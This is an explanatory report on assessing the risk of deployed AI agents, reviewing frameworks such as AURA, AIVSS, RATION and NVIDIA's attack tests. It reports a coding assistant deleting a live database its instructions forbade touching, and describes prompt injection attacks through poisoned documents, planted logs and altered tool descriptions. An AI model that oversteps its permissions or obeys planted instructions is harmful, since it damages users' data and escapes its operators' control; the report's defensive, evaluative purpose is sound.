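# Assessing the risk of AI agents: the shortage of dedicated tools and the limits of current safety measurement

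## What it means to assess the risk of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and instructions that let it choose and carry out several actions towards a goal. The model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a web search, a database query or a payment.

Definitions differ on how much independence an agent must have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reserves the term for systems that work "with little to no human oversight". *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), requires only some independent planning and action over multiple steps, and it covers agents whose every action a person must approve.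 The looser definition suits risk assessment better because it lets assessors examine how much oversight an agent has instead of assuming there is little or none.

The agents in "agent-based risk assessment" are AI agents. The phrase is unrelated to agent-based modelling, which simulates many simple actors, such as drivers or traders, interacting under fixed rules.

### One model, two deployments

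A deployment is one agent in one setting, with its particular permissions, users, data and oversight. Suppose a firm uses the same model for two agents. One is a research assistant that can read customer records and write summaries for staff. The other maintains the database and can delete records. If the model confuses customers with similar names equally often in both jobs, the research assistant will sometimes write an incorrect summary, which a careful reader may catch, while the database agent will sometimes delete the wrong customer's account.

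A test of the model alone would give both agents the same error rate. The agents differ in their action-space, IMDA's term for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. IMDA treats this separately from autonomy, the degree to which an agent can decide how to reach its goal. Risk also depends on whether an action can be reversed. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but it can't take back an email sent to an outside party. In the database case, reversibility depends largely on the firm's backups, which are not part of the agent.

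The research assistant can still cause harm with read-only access. It can produce a false figure that someone acts on, and if it can also reach the web, a hidden instruction on a page may cause it to pass customer data to a stranger. Its risk scenarios are different and need their own assessment.

An agent may be able to do things its instructions forbid, so an assessor who reads only the instructions can miss the danger. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, likewise traces a group of incidents to agents' access to tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases.

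Researchers agree fairly widely that risk assessment should cover the whole system. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, treat safety as a property that emerges from the interaction of models, tools and data. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, also consider systems, including tools and interfaces, rather than stand-alone models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, notes that results may depend heavily on how testers configure a system. It therefore asks them to report the system version, the environment, the task and the criteria for success, without which a score cannot be tied to a particular deployment.

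### Risk as a set of scenarios

In everyday speech "risk" can mean a danger, a probability or a possible loss. The classical definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, whose main examples are nuclear. To analyse a risk, they argue, is to answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, and the risk is the complete set of scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences:

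R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability, and xᵢ is the damage it causes. A very short version for the database assistant might look like this. The figures are illustrative, and those in the second column are frequencies per year.

| Scenario | Times a year | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a wrong record; staff restore it the same day | 20 | €200 |
| The agent deletes a batch of records; staff recover only some | 0.5 | €20,000 |
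| The agent deletes the database and its backups | 0.002 | €2,000,000 |

Multiplying frequency by loss gives €4,000 a year for both the top and bottom rows, even though the top row is a minor running cost and the bottom row could close the firm. Kaplan and Garrick reject the popular formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer a curve that shows, for each size of loss, how often a loss at least that large occurs. In the example, losses of €200 or more occur about 20 times a year, losses of €20,000 or more about once in two years, and a loss of €2,000,000 once in 500 years. The far end of the curve is the tail risk, the risk from rare events that cause very large harm.

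Legal and technical texts define risk more briefly. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine the two. Rabanser and colleagues multiply them in their safety score and credit this method to Kaplan and Garrick, who had argued against it. Rabanser and colleagues partly make up for this by leaving the safety score out of their overall average, arguing that averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

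The frequencies in the table depend on exposure, which is how often an agent is in a position to cause a given harm. If the database assistant deletes 40,000 records a year and picks the wrong one once in 2,000 times, the firm gets its 20 wrong deletions. With half the workload, the same agent would make ten. A test could estimate the error rate, but the number of deletions a year can only come from the deployment.

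A frequency such as once in 500 years has to be estimated, because nobody has observed a database assistant for that long. Kaplan and Garrick therefore separate frequency, which is how often a scenario would occur if one could repeat the same course of action many times, from probability, which is how confident one is about that frequency. Their fuller definition replaces each single frequency with a spread of values. The entry in the bottom row, for example, might run from once in 50 years to once in 5,000. The spread depends on what the assessor knows, and they argue that risk itself does too. In their example, a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said it was safe to reach inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would not.

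Kaplan and Garrick put the scenarios that nobody has listed into a category called "other" and estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This works tolerably well for a type of plant with decades of operation behind it, but when an agent went live only last month, the absence of surprises is weak evidence.

A risk estimate can leave out important scenarios. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its study of the Fukushima nuclear accident, reports that the plant's owner had put the frequency of core damage at about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. Those analyses covered events inside the plant but not earthquakes or tsunamis. They also treated each reactor separately and assumed that a neighbouring unit could supply power in a blackout, which was not possible for three of the reactors. A single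 accident cannot prove that the one-in-a-million figure was wrong, but in this case the missing scenarios are known. Nuclear engineers have elaborate methods for listing scenarios, including fault trees and event trees, but these did not prevent the omission of tsunamis.

### Capability, hazard, failure and harm

Much confusion about agent safety comes from using the words capability, hazard, failure and harm interchangeably. A capability is what a system can do, and how competently, under specific conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying safety engineering to advanced AI, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A failure occurs when the system does not operate as its developer or user intended. Harm is the damage that people, organisations or other systems actually suffer.

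With the database assistant, the ability to write a delete command is a capability. Permission to run that command on live customer records is a hazard. Deleting the wrong customer is a failure, and the harm begins when that customer cannot access their money. The chain can stop at any point. If staff restore the record within minutes, for example, the failure causes hardly any harm. Harm can also occur without a failure in this sense, as when a dishonest employee tells the agent to delete evidence and it complies.

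Kaplan and Garrick use the ocean to illustrate the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard to everyone, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. In their notation, a hazard is the set of scenarios and consequences without their likelihoods. Usage varies, and Bengio and colleagues apply "hazard" to events and activities, where safety engineers would speak of a hazardous event.

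### Robustness and edge cases

Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs, tools or surroundings change. Rabanser and colleagues test it with ordinary disturbances: a tool that times out, a database that returns its columns in a new order, a customer who writes "end my plan" where the script expected "cancel my subscription". They leave out deliberate attacks, which Bengio and colleagues count as part of robustness, so two studies of robustness may measure different things.

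An edge case is an unusual but possible input or condition at the limits of what a system was built to handle, such as two customers who share a name and a date of birth. Each edge case is rare, but an agent encounters it more often the more it acts. The database assistant will encounter a condition that arises once in 10,000 deletions four times a year.

A robustness figure is always conditional. For example, an agent might still complete 90% of its tasks when a tool times out. To fill a row in the table of scenarios, we also need to know how many timeouts occur in a working week and how much damage the failed tasks cause.

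### What counts as a risk assessment tool

Several kinds of publication present themselves as help with agent risk, and it is easy to take one for another.

A taxonomy sorts things into named classes. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), for instance, classifies unsafe agent behaviour by its source, by 14 failure modes such as "Failure to Validate Tool Outputs", and by 10 kinds of harm, including financial and psychological harm. This helps an assessor list scenarios, but it does not give the frequency of any of them.

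A governance framework, such as IMDA's, sets out what an organisation should consider and who should be accountable for it. IMDA's document lists factors that raise the impact of an error, such as access to sensitive data and irreversible actions, and factors that raise its likelihood, such as task complexity and contact with outside systems. It leaves the organisation to estimate the risk.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It produces frequencies for the tasks in that set.

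*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) describes an inventory of an agent's components and capabilities, including its autonomy, tools and memory, with a risk score out of 100. The average score across 13 agents was 53.5, and the open-source agent AutoGPT scored highest at 71. Seven of the 13 combined high autonomy with high-risk tools, which the paper calls "a review-priority signal" and expressly not a safety verdict. The scores are best read the same way, since they are not probabilities of harm.

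A standalone risk assessment tool, by contrast, has to meet four conditions:

- It takes a particular agent in a particular deployment.
- It returns both the likelihood and the severity of what could go wrong.
- It states how uncertain those estimates are.
- Someone has checked its estimates against what later happened.

These conditions are hard to meet, especially the last, because checking an estimate of a rare disaster can take longer than the agent will be in service. A tool that meets only two or three of them may still be well worth using. The conditions also don't require a verdict on whether to deploy the agent. Kaplan and Garrick insist that a risk can be judged acceptable only alongside the costs and benefits of the alternatives, and weighing those is up to whoever makes the decision.

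### The two claims

The strongest form of the first claim is that no tool for AI agents meets the standard, so a team about to deploy one must devise its own assessment or go without. A fair amount of evidence supports this. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who develop agent products, 10 of 35 participants struggled with risk assessment because they lacked resources. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said "there is almost no way to say that this is correct". The other 25 did not necessarily have good tools, as they may not have raised the matter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points to a structural reason: conventional assessment requires a full list of what an activity involves before it starts, and a broad-purpose agent has no such list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the structured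 risk techniques of nuclear safety and flight control are "not yet widely used" for AI. European rules ask developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

Some tools for assessing the risk of AI agents already exist, so the claim that there are none is false if taken literally. *agent-risk* (2026) offers a risk assessment specifically for changes to AI agents, and Ghosh and colleagues built a procedure for discovering risks in a working agent and released records of more than 10,000 runs. Whether the claim holds in a looser sense depends on how many of the four conditions such tools satisfy.

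The second claim is about safety diligence, the checks people make on a system before they rely on it, and particularly the checks that produce numbers. In its strongest form, the claim is that these numbers mostly measure robustness under deliberately unusual conditions, so they cannot show how likely or how severe harm would be in ordinary use. The Singapore document also gives this some support, because it reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what they do reliably in real work.

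However, this claim can be disputed on the facts. Of the twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues propose, only three concern robustness. Four compare repeated runs under identical conditions, three assess whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and two record rule violations and their severity. More fundamentally, the worst losses may arise under unusual conditions. If so, it is not a mistake to test under those conditions, but we still need to know how often they occur in a given deployment.

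## The tools that exist for assessing agents

Even papers that propose risk tools for agents describe a shortage of them. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), for example, presents its scoring framework as an answer to "the absence of unified tools for evaluating risks in agentic AI". But a team deploying an agent can now choose among checklists, scoring systems, attack tests and software that restrains the agent while it works. This section applies the four criteria from the previous one: whether a tool assesses a particular deployment, whether it estimates both likelihood and severity, whether it reports its uncertainty, and whether anyone has compared its estimates with what later happened.

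### What general audit frameworks cover

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) gives some idea of how far a firm could extend its existing AI audit to its agents. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, who work for the auditing company Eticas, compared the company's list of AI risks with 18 outside frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, several international standards and research catalogues. For each of eight categories of risk, they recorded whether a framework contained a close match, a weaker match or no match.

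The category "Agentic AI" covers risks from autonomous actions, tool use and interaction between agents. It had a close match in five of the 18 frameworks, three of which were written specifically for agents. It had a weaker match in two others, the AI Act and the general risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The other 11 had no match. By comparison, bias and fairness had close matches in 12 frameworks.

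This manual comparison of vocabulary probably overstates the gap, because a framework with no category for agents can still apply to them. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity, for instance, apply to a high-risk system whether or not it uses tools. But an auditor following any of the 11 lists will not be prompted to ask which tools an agent can call or what it can delete.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and criticize almost all of them for only listing risks. Eticas itself has so far defined test methods for five of its categories, not including agentic AI.

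### Checklists and governance plans

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* was made for agents and is the simplest of the tools. A security practitioner answers seven questions about controls, such as whether the agent has its own narrowly scoped credentials, keeps a record of its actions, and has been tested against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. The web page then returns a report that separates the controls in place from those that "need consideration" and explains how the controls reduce the risks of rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure.

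The questions don't cover the agent's job, how often it acts or how much harm a mistake would do. The research assistant and the database agent from the previous section would receive the same report if they had the same controls. Google offers the assessment "for informational purposes only", as a way to start conversations. It can reveal a missing control, but it doesn't produce an estimate that could be checked against later events.

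*AGENTSAFE* (2025), by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM, proposes a much more extensive framework, with nine components that run from design to continuous improvement. An organisation first lists everything the agent can do, then matches each capability to an entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks, to produce a risk register. For a healthcare agent, one row pairs access to patient records with the risk that a case summary leaks a patient's identity. Later components turn the register into access rules, tests, monitoring and a series of escalating interventions that ends with a kill switch. Some examples set exact targets, such as a hospital requiring the system to halt any unauthorised attempt to open a patient's records within 200 milliseconds, with 99.9% reliability.

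Before deployment, the organisation would run 50 to 100 test scenarios and combine the results into a Risk Coverage Score, which it could weight by the likelihood and severity of each risk. Khan and colleagues do not explain where those likelihoods would come from. *AGENTSAFE* also reports no scores, because its validation section is a plan for future tests. Even a high score would apply only to risks in the register, so an omitted risk, like the tsunami at Fukushima, would still go unmeasured. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) stops at a similar stage, illustrating its method with a hypothetical agent that makes phone calls.

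### Scoring a vulnerability: AIVSS

The standard system for rating software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. Ghosh and colleagues consider it suitable for conventional flaws in an AI product but insufficient for harm to users, because a weakness in one component of an agent can cause damage elsewhere. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, argues that because CVSS rates the fixed properties of a piece of software, it misses how easily planted text can hijack an agent's instructions. It also misses how two skills can become more dangerous together, as when one reads private files and another sends data out.

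The AI vulnerability scoring system, AIVSS, is meant to fix this. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common security flaws, runs the project and intends the scores to inform decisions about whether to keep using an agent system, limit its features or withdraw it. The current draft dates from March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026).

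An outside analysis shows how an earlier draft, version 0.5, works in practice. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applies it to the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for payments that agents make on a user's behalf. The analyst first gives each threat a CVSS score, then rates ten factors that could make the threat worse in an agent, including autonomy, tool use, memory and opacity. The ten ratings add up to a second score, also from 0 to 10. The final figure is the mean of the two, adjusted for how mature the threat is (ThM) and for any mitigation (MF):

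AIVSS = ½ (CVSS + agentic factors) × ThM × MF

Eight threats to the payments protocol reached the "High" band. *Beyond the Mandate* justifies averaging the CVSS score with the sum of the agentic factors on the grounds that the mean stays between 0 and 10 and gives both halves equal weight. But the mean can also make a flaw look milder than it did under CVSS alone, even though the flaw is no safer. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9 in an agent whose agentic factors add up to 3 has a mean of 6 before the two adjustments. In one of the paper's own comparisons, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 ends up at 6.3. A team that sorted ordinary flaws by CVSS and agent flaws by AIVSS in a single queue could easily fix them in the wrong order.

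AIVSS is useful for ranking threats to the same system. But it rates one threat at a time, and the closest it comes to likelihood is an adjustment for threat maturity, which doesn't measure how often a threat occurs. A firm could not use it to estimate how many bad payments to expect in a year.

### AURA and the trouble with averages

AURA (Agent aUtonomy Risk Assessment) comes closer to a complete assessment of an agent. It calculates risk the same way many home-made risk scores do. People can use it through a web page before deployment, or build it into the agent as a software package that checks each action before the agent takes it.

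The process has seven steps. The first, which is optional, breaks the agent's work into single actions, such as submitting a form. A language model then describes the context of each action, including the website, the user and the sensitivity of the data. Next, the model proposes relevant dimensions of risk, such as privacy, consent or reversibility, and then scores the action on each of them from 0 to 1. The software combines these scores into a risk profile, selects safeguards to match, and stores the record so that people can inspect and override it. Human reviewers can step in during the process, particularly when the software flags a result as uncertain.

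The overall score is a weighted sum:

γ = Σ_d u_d Σ_c p(c|d) · s(c,d)

Here s(c,d) is the action's score on dimension d in context c. The weight u_d reflects how important the dimension is, and p(c|d) divides that importance among the contexts in which the dimension applies. Dividing γ by the total of the weights and multiplying by 100 gives a figure from 0 to 100. In other words, the final score is a weighted average. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer these sample thresholds:

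| Score | Label | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Low | Approve the action automatically |
| 30–60 | Medium | Apply safeguards that suit the distribution of risk |
| 60–100 | High | Refer the action to a person |

Suppose the database agent proposes to delete a batch of records, and AURA assesses the action on ten equally weighted dimensions, each in a single context. Nine dimensions score 0.1. The tenth, reversibility, scores 1.0 because the firm has no backup. The average is (9 × 0.1 + 1.0) / 10 = 0.19, so the overall score is 19. According to the sample table, this is a low risk, and the agent may go ahead without asking anyone.

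The framework does have an answer to this. Alongside the average it calculates a variance, which measures how unevenly the risk is spread:

σ² = [9 × (0.1 − 0.19)² + (1.0 − 0.19)²] / 10 = 0.0729

Multiplying the square root, 0.27, by 200 gives a "concentration coefficient" of 54 on a scale that also runs from 0 to 100. For actions with a low average and a high variance, Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers, which here would lead a reviewer to the missing backup. A firm can also write its own rule that refers an action to a person whenever a single dimension scores high.

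The set-up therefore determines whether the deletion goes ahead. The sample table uses only the average, so a firm that adopted only the table would approve the deletion. The concentration coefficient is optional, and the paper gives no threshold for high variance.

Unequal weights can make the problem worse. The paper suggests, as an example, giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions such as fairness and transparency, 40% to industry dimensions, and 10% to the operational risks of the particular action. An action that scored 1.0 on every operational risk and zero on everything else would then receive a 10.

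Eticas takes the opposite approach and grades by the worst result. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published test results for an early version of GPT-4, which had been given people's email addresses and should have kept them private. It disclosed them in 0% of trials under the mildest test condition, 51% under a stronger one and 84% under the strongest. The average, 45%, would hide both the absence of disclosures under the mildest condition and their frequency under the strongest. Eticas records the lowest grade, E, and notes whether the problem is isolated or systemic, because the worst result alone doesn't show whether there was one bad finding or many. The worst result is the better guide for irreversible actions, while an average is more defensible when a firm is comparing many minor risks to decide where to spend its money.

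The scores that go into the sum are another problem. A language model assigns them, with human review, and each score combines likelihood and severity, so a privacy score of 0.1 doesn't mean a one-in-ten chance of a breach. Each score also applies to a single action, so an agent that deletes ten records a year would get the same score per deletion as one that deletes 40,000. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models have weaknesses as judges, including that a model may respond differently to two statements with the same meaning. They conclude that such models cannot provide reliable risk evaluation alone in most contexts, which is why AURA includes human reviewers. To save time, however, AURA reuses a stored score whenever an identical action comes up again, so a mistakenly low score would persist until someone noticed it.

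The paper's only case study is of a web agent that signs users up for accounts and fills in forms. The agent is about to submit an unverified user's personal details to an untrusted site. AURA scores the action at 0.58, or 58 out of 100, with the highest ratings for consent (0.80) and autonomy (0.72). The agent pauses, confirms which email address to use and verifies the user's identity before it continues. Under the sample table, a score of 60 would have sent the case to a person. The output doesn't show whether the difference between 58 and 60 is meaningful. It lists a variance of 0.07 under "uncertainty", but the paper defines this as the spread of risk across dimensions. If the model had guessed 0.5 for every dimension, the variance would be zero even if the guesses were poor.

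Under "Observed Value", the case study lists fewer unintended registrations and less leaked data, but it doesn't count either or compare the results with the same agent running without AURA. It is best read as a demonstration of how the software behaves. Nobody has yet tested whether a score of 58 in fact indicates more risk than a score of 19.

### Attacking a working agent: NVIDIA's framework

Ghosh and colleagues collected evidence from a working agent instead of relying on ratings. Their case study is NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches a collection of documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and produces a report. If a poisoned document has no effect on such a system, someone testing it from the outside can't tell whether the agent resisted the document or never retrieved it. The team therefore inserted malicious text directly at chosen points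 between the components and measured its effect at three later stages.

The team wrote 22 attack scenarios, in which the attacker tries, for example, to place a phishing link in the report or to falsify a company's financial figures. Each scenario had 21 versions of the attack, and they ran each version five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. A scoring rule, which in most scenarios was a language model acting as judge, rated each outcome from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for complete success.

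The results depended on where the attack came from. When the user's own request was malicious, the mean score rose slightly, from 0.42 at the first summary to 0.44 in the final report. When the malicious text arrived through search results, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, as later rounds of editing weakened its effect. The pipeline therefore offers some protection against poisoned sources but practically none against a malicious user. Nineteen of the 22 scenarios, including some with a very low mean score, succeeded fully at least once in their 105 runs.

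The team then tested defences on a separate set of 2,200 requests for harmful content. Adding rules to the agent's instructions and using a small filtering model reduced the share of successful attacks from 24.0% to 3.7%. Such figures depend on how the judge scores outputs. In the first experiment, the judge's score exactly matched that of human reviewers in 76.8% of a sample of 99 outputs, and it was rarely off by more than half a point. In the second, replacing the judge with a filtering model would have lowered the success rate without defences from 24% to 21%.

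Of all the tools reviewed here, this one yields the best evidence about a particular agent. But it still doesn't estimate risk as Ghosh and colleagues define it, which is a combination of likelihood and severity. Inserting the malicious text directly makes the test more informative about the agent's components, but the scores then apply only to cases where the text has already got in. They don't measure how often that would happen at a real company. The mean score doesn't reflect severity either, because it gives a false medical claim the same weight as a meaningless phrase that the attacker wanted in the report. The framework does rank types of risk by impact, but it lists tool misuse as low impact in one table and as high severity in another.

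The choice of agent also limits the findings. AI-Q follows a fixed sequence of steps and its tools can only read data, so the study could not cover an agent that deletes data or makes payments. The study also left out accidental failures that involve no attacker, so an agent that confused two customers with similar names would have passed.

### Limiting what an agent can do in one task: RATION

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) assesses risk during the task itself, because a series of permitted actions can add up to a dangerous one. In the paper's example, a planted log entry causes an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but the service never comes back up.

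RATION, developed mainly at the AI company Perplexity, applies two kinds of limit to an agent. Some come from the user's request, such as a spending cap or the only permitted recipient of an email, and the software blocks any action that breaks them. Others are based on earlier runs. The software counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or affect an outside party, and the tokens (small units of text) that the model processes. For each type of task, it sets a limit that only one in 20 earlier normal runs exceeded. When the next call would pass the limit, the software holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the limit by half so that a long but legitimate task can continue.

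Du and colleagues tested this against planted instructions on four benchmarks. On DTap, the hardest, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that got the agent to do what it shouldn't) fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks under attack with the protection than without it. On the other three benchmarks, attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. This is a strong result for a security product, because many of the 13 rival defences reduced successful attacks only by making the agent much less useful.

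The paper offers less evidence about measuring risk. When the researchers added the controls one at a time in the telecoms part of DTap, limits based on the user's request cut attack success from 42.3% to 14.7%. A list of permitted tools lowered it to 6.4%, and adding the running totals made no further difference. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, the totals reduced attack success from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack. Most of the protection came from rules about what the agent may do, and rather little from the running totals that the paper calls risk.

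Those quantities measure activity. An agent can delete a database with one call, well within any limit on the number of calls, while thorough and harmless research may need dozens. In another test, an attacker altered the description of a billing tool, and the agent told a customer that a $75.89 bill was $80.00. The agent had made the correct call, so RATION had nothing to block. Du and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and suggest that users add measures suited to their own field. A running total of money spent or records deleted would track losses much more closely.

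### How far "absence" is still the right word

The table sets the six tools against the yardstick.

| Tool | Particular deployment | Likelihood and severity | Uncertainty | Compared with later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's self-assessment | Its controls only | Neither | Not stated | No |
| AGENTSAFE | Yes, in a risk register | Proposed as weights | Not stated | No; tests only planned |
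| AIVSS | One threat at a time | Severity, with threat maturity in place of frequency | Not stated | None known |
| AURA | Yes, action by action | Mixed in one rating | Spread across dimensions only | No |
| NVIDIA's framework | Yes | Attack success, with rough severity ranks | Confidence intervals for attack results | No |
| RATION | Yes, from past runs and the user's request | Neither; it counts activity | Not stated for its limits | No; benchmark attacks only |

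Tools for assessing agents do exist, and most of the six can be fitted to a particular agent. A team could sensibly combine several of them: a register to list what might go wrong, attack tests to find weak points, and limits on what the agent can do in one task. The more serious gap is that none of the tools estimates how often a given harm would occur in a working year.

No tool in the table is known to have passed a comparison with later events, the condition most often unmet. This is understandable for rare disasters, but much less so for small, frequent errors. A firm that expects its database agent to delete 20 wrong records a year could check that forecast against its own logs after a few months, and a tool that did well on such forecasts would earn some trust for harder ones. Satta Chiris and Mishra also make a narrower complaint, that the field lacks a "unified, empirically validated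 framework" for assessing agents. The part about empirical validation is still true, and it applies to AURA too.

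## Why few tools have been built or adopted

None of the six tools in the previous section forecasts how often an agent will cause a given harm in a working year. Some of the reasons can be found in interviews with developers, what companies publish about their agents, and the laws and standards that apply to them. The evidence is much better for some reasons than for others.

### Interviews with 35 developers at IBM

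For *The Perils of Agency*, researchers interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. All had built agents for users and tried to reduce the risks. Customer support and information technology were the most common fields, with seven participants each, followed by corporate services with six.

Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles, such as privacy or accountability, that they were most worried about for their product, and rated how relevant related risks were to it. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random. The developer then ranked these by importance and explained their highest and lowest rankings.

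Fourteen participants considered how a risk would affect the quality of the agent's work. Participants also considered user adoption (13), failures in live service (12), legal compliance (11) and business objectives (nine). Harms less directly related to the product received less attention. One developer gave low priority to the risk of exploiting users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map". Fourteen participants also considered how robust they believed their system to be. One was less worried about faulty tool calls partly because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore", though a measured error rate would have been a firmer basis for that judgement.

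The last exercise was a bow-tie analysis, a method that other safety-critical industries use. The developer placed one risk in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then added controls on each side. For the database agent from the first section, deleting the wrong customer would go in the middle. Similar names would be a cause, and a customer locked out of an account would be a consequence. A confirmation step would help prevent the deletion, and a backup would limit the damage. The exercise produces scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

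The interviews brought up many obstacles to dealing with risk. These were among the most common:

| Obstacle | Participants, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Engineering cost of controls | 22 |
| Controls that are themselves inconsistent | 17 |
| Limited ownership of risks | 15 |
| Lack of mature controls | 13 |
| Controls that reduce the agent's performance | 12 |
| Lack of ways to assess risk | 10 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
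| Time pressure | 9 |

Only one row is directly about assessment. The largest number, 22, is for the cost of building and maintaining safeguards such as access rules and checks on prompts. This cost may still affect assessment, since a team that can't afford to fix a risk has less reason to measure it, but the interviews did not test this.

The complaint about inconsistency is more relevant to the tools, because many controls use one language model to check another. One developer objected that this meant "introducing another point of failure". The same objection applies to AURA, whose risk scores come from a language model.

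The developers who struggled with assessment described three problems. One was the lack of ground truth, a set of known correct answers to check the agent's work against. Staff can usually tell whether the database agent deleted the right customer. For the legal and compliance agent from the first section, the right answer may be a matter of judgement, and developers can't measure an error rate unless people agree on what counts as an error.

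General benchmarks were also a poor fit for specialised work. One developer concluded that teams doing such work need their own test examples, but struggled to get enough from the client. Participants also worried that even an established benchmark might not reflect live use, where, as one put it, "sometimes unexpected things happen". A client willing to supply examples would ease the shortage, and records from a cautious launch would help show how the agent behaves in live use, but neither would help much if experts can't agree on what the agent should have done.

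These findings come from developers at a single company, IBM, who had already dealt with agent risks and so were probably more aware of them than most. IBM had an AI ethics board and its own governance software, although the researchers did not examine how well these covered agents. A start-up might have fewer resources or fewer competing teams, and the study can't show which would matter more. The three people who coded the transcripts worked for IBM at the time, but to guard against bias they developed the themes in discussion with authors from outside the company.

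*The Perils of Agency* concludes that the gap "does not strictly stem from the absence" of risk resources, and cites several that already help with identifying and governing risks. One participant, a developer, had difficulty finding a tool worth trusting and described having to separate "the noise from the quality" among the growing number of testing frameworks.

### What companies publish about their agents

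*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of December 31, 2025. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including eight on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries in those eight areas (56%).

Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent itself. According to the Index's website, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only these four of the 13 had any published safety evaluation of the agent.

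Safety entries were most often empty for agents that businesses configure for their own workflows (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). Claude Code had information for all eight safety entries, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it for only one. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, even though it was among the most autonomous agents in the index and security researchers had reported several prompt injection weaknesses in 2025.

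An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, because the index relies on public information. It uses "None" only for confirmed absence and "None found" otherwise. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but developers of only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. The index also excludes specialised and internal agents, so it offers little evidence about products like some of those in the IBM study, and its figures are now almost a year old. But unpublished tests are of little use to a firm choosing an agent. Most firms buying one of these products at the end of 2025 would have had to start their own assessment with almost no safety results from the supplier.

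### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a calculation of risk. Jackson and colleagues explain that it calls on signatories to model systemic risks, by tracing how they could arise, and to estimate them. Measure 3.3 requires "state of the art" methods, a term the Code doesn't define. The measure applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

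American state laws also focus on model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. Jackson and colleagues note that it leaves the details of risk assessment largely open. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois has gone further and is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

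These duties fall on the companies that make the most advanced models. If another firm connects such a model to its customer database, these duties don't require the firm to estimate how often the agent will delete the wrong record. The firm could learn something about the model from an audit of the developer, but nothing about its own permissions or backups. Other laws do apply to deployers, such as the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and data protection law for agents that handle personal data. But the new rules on frontier AI do little to create a market for assessments of individual deployments.

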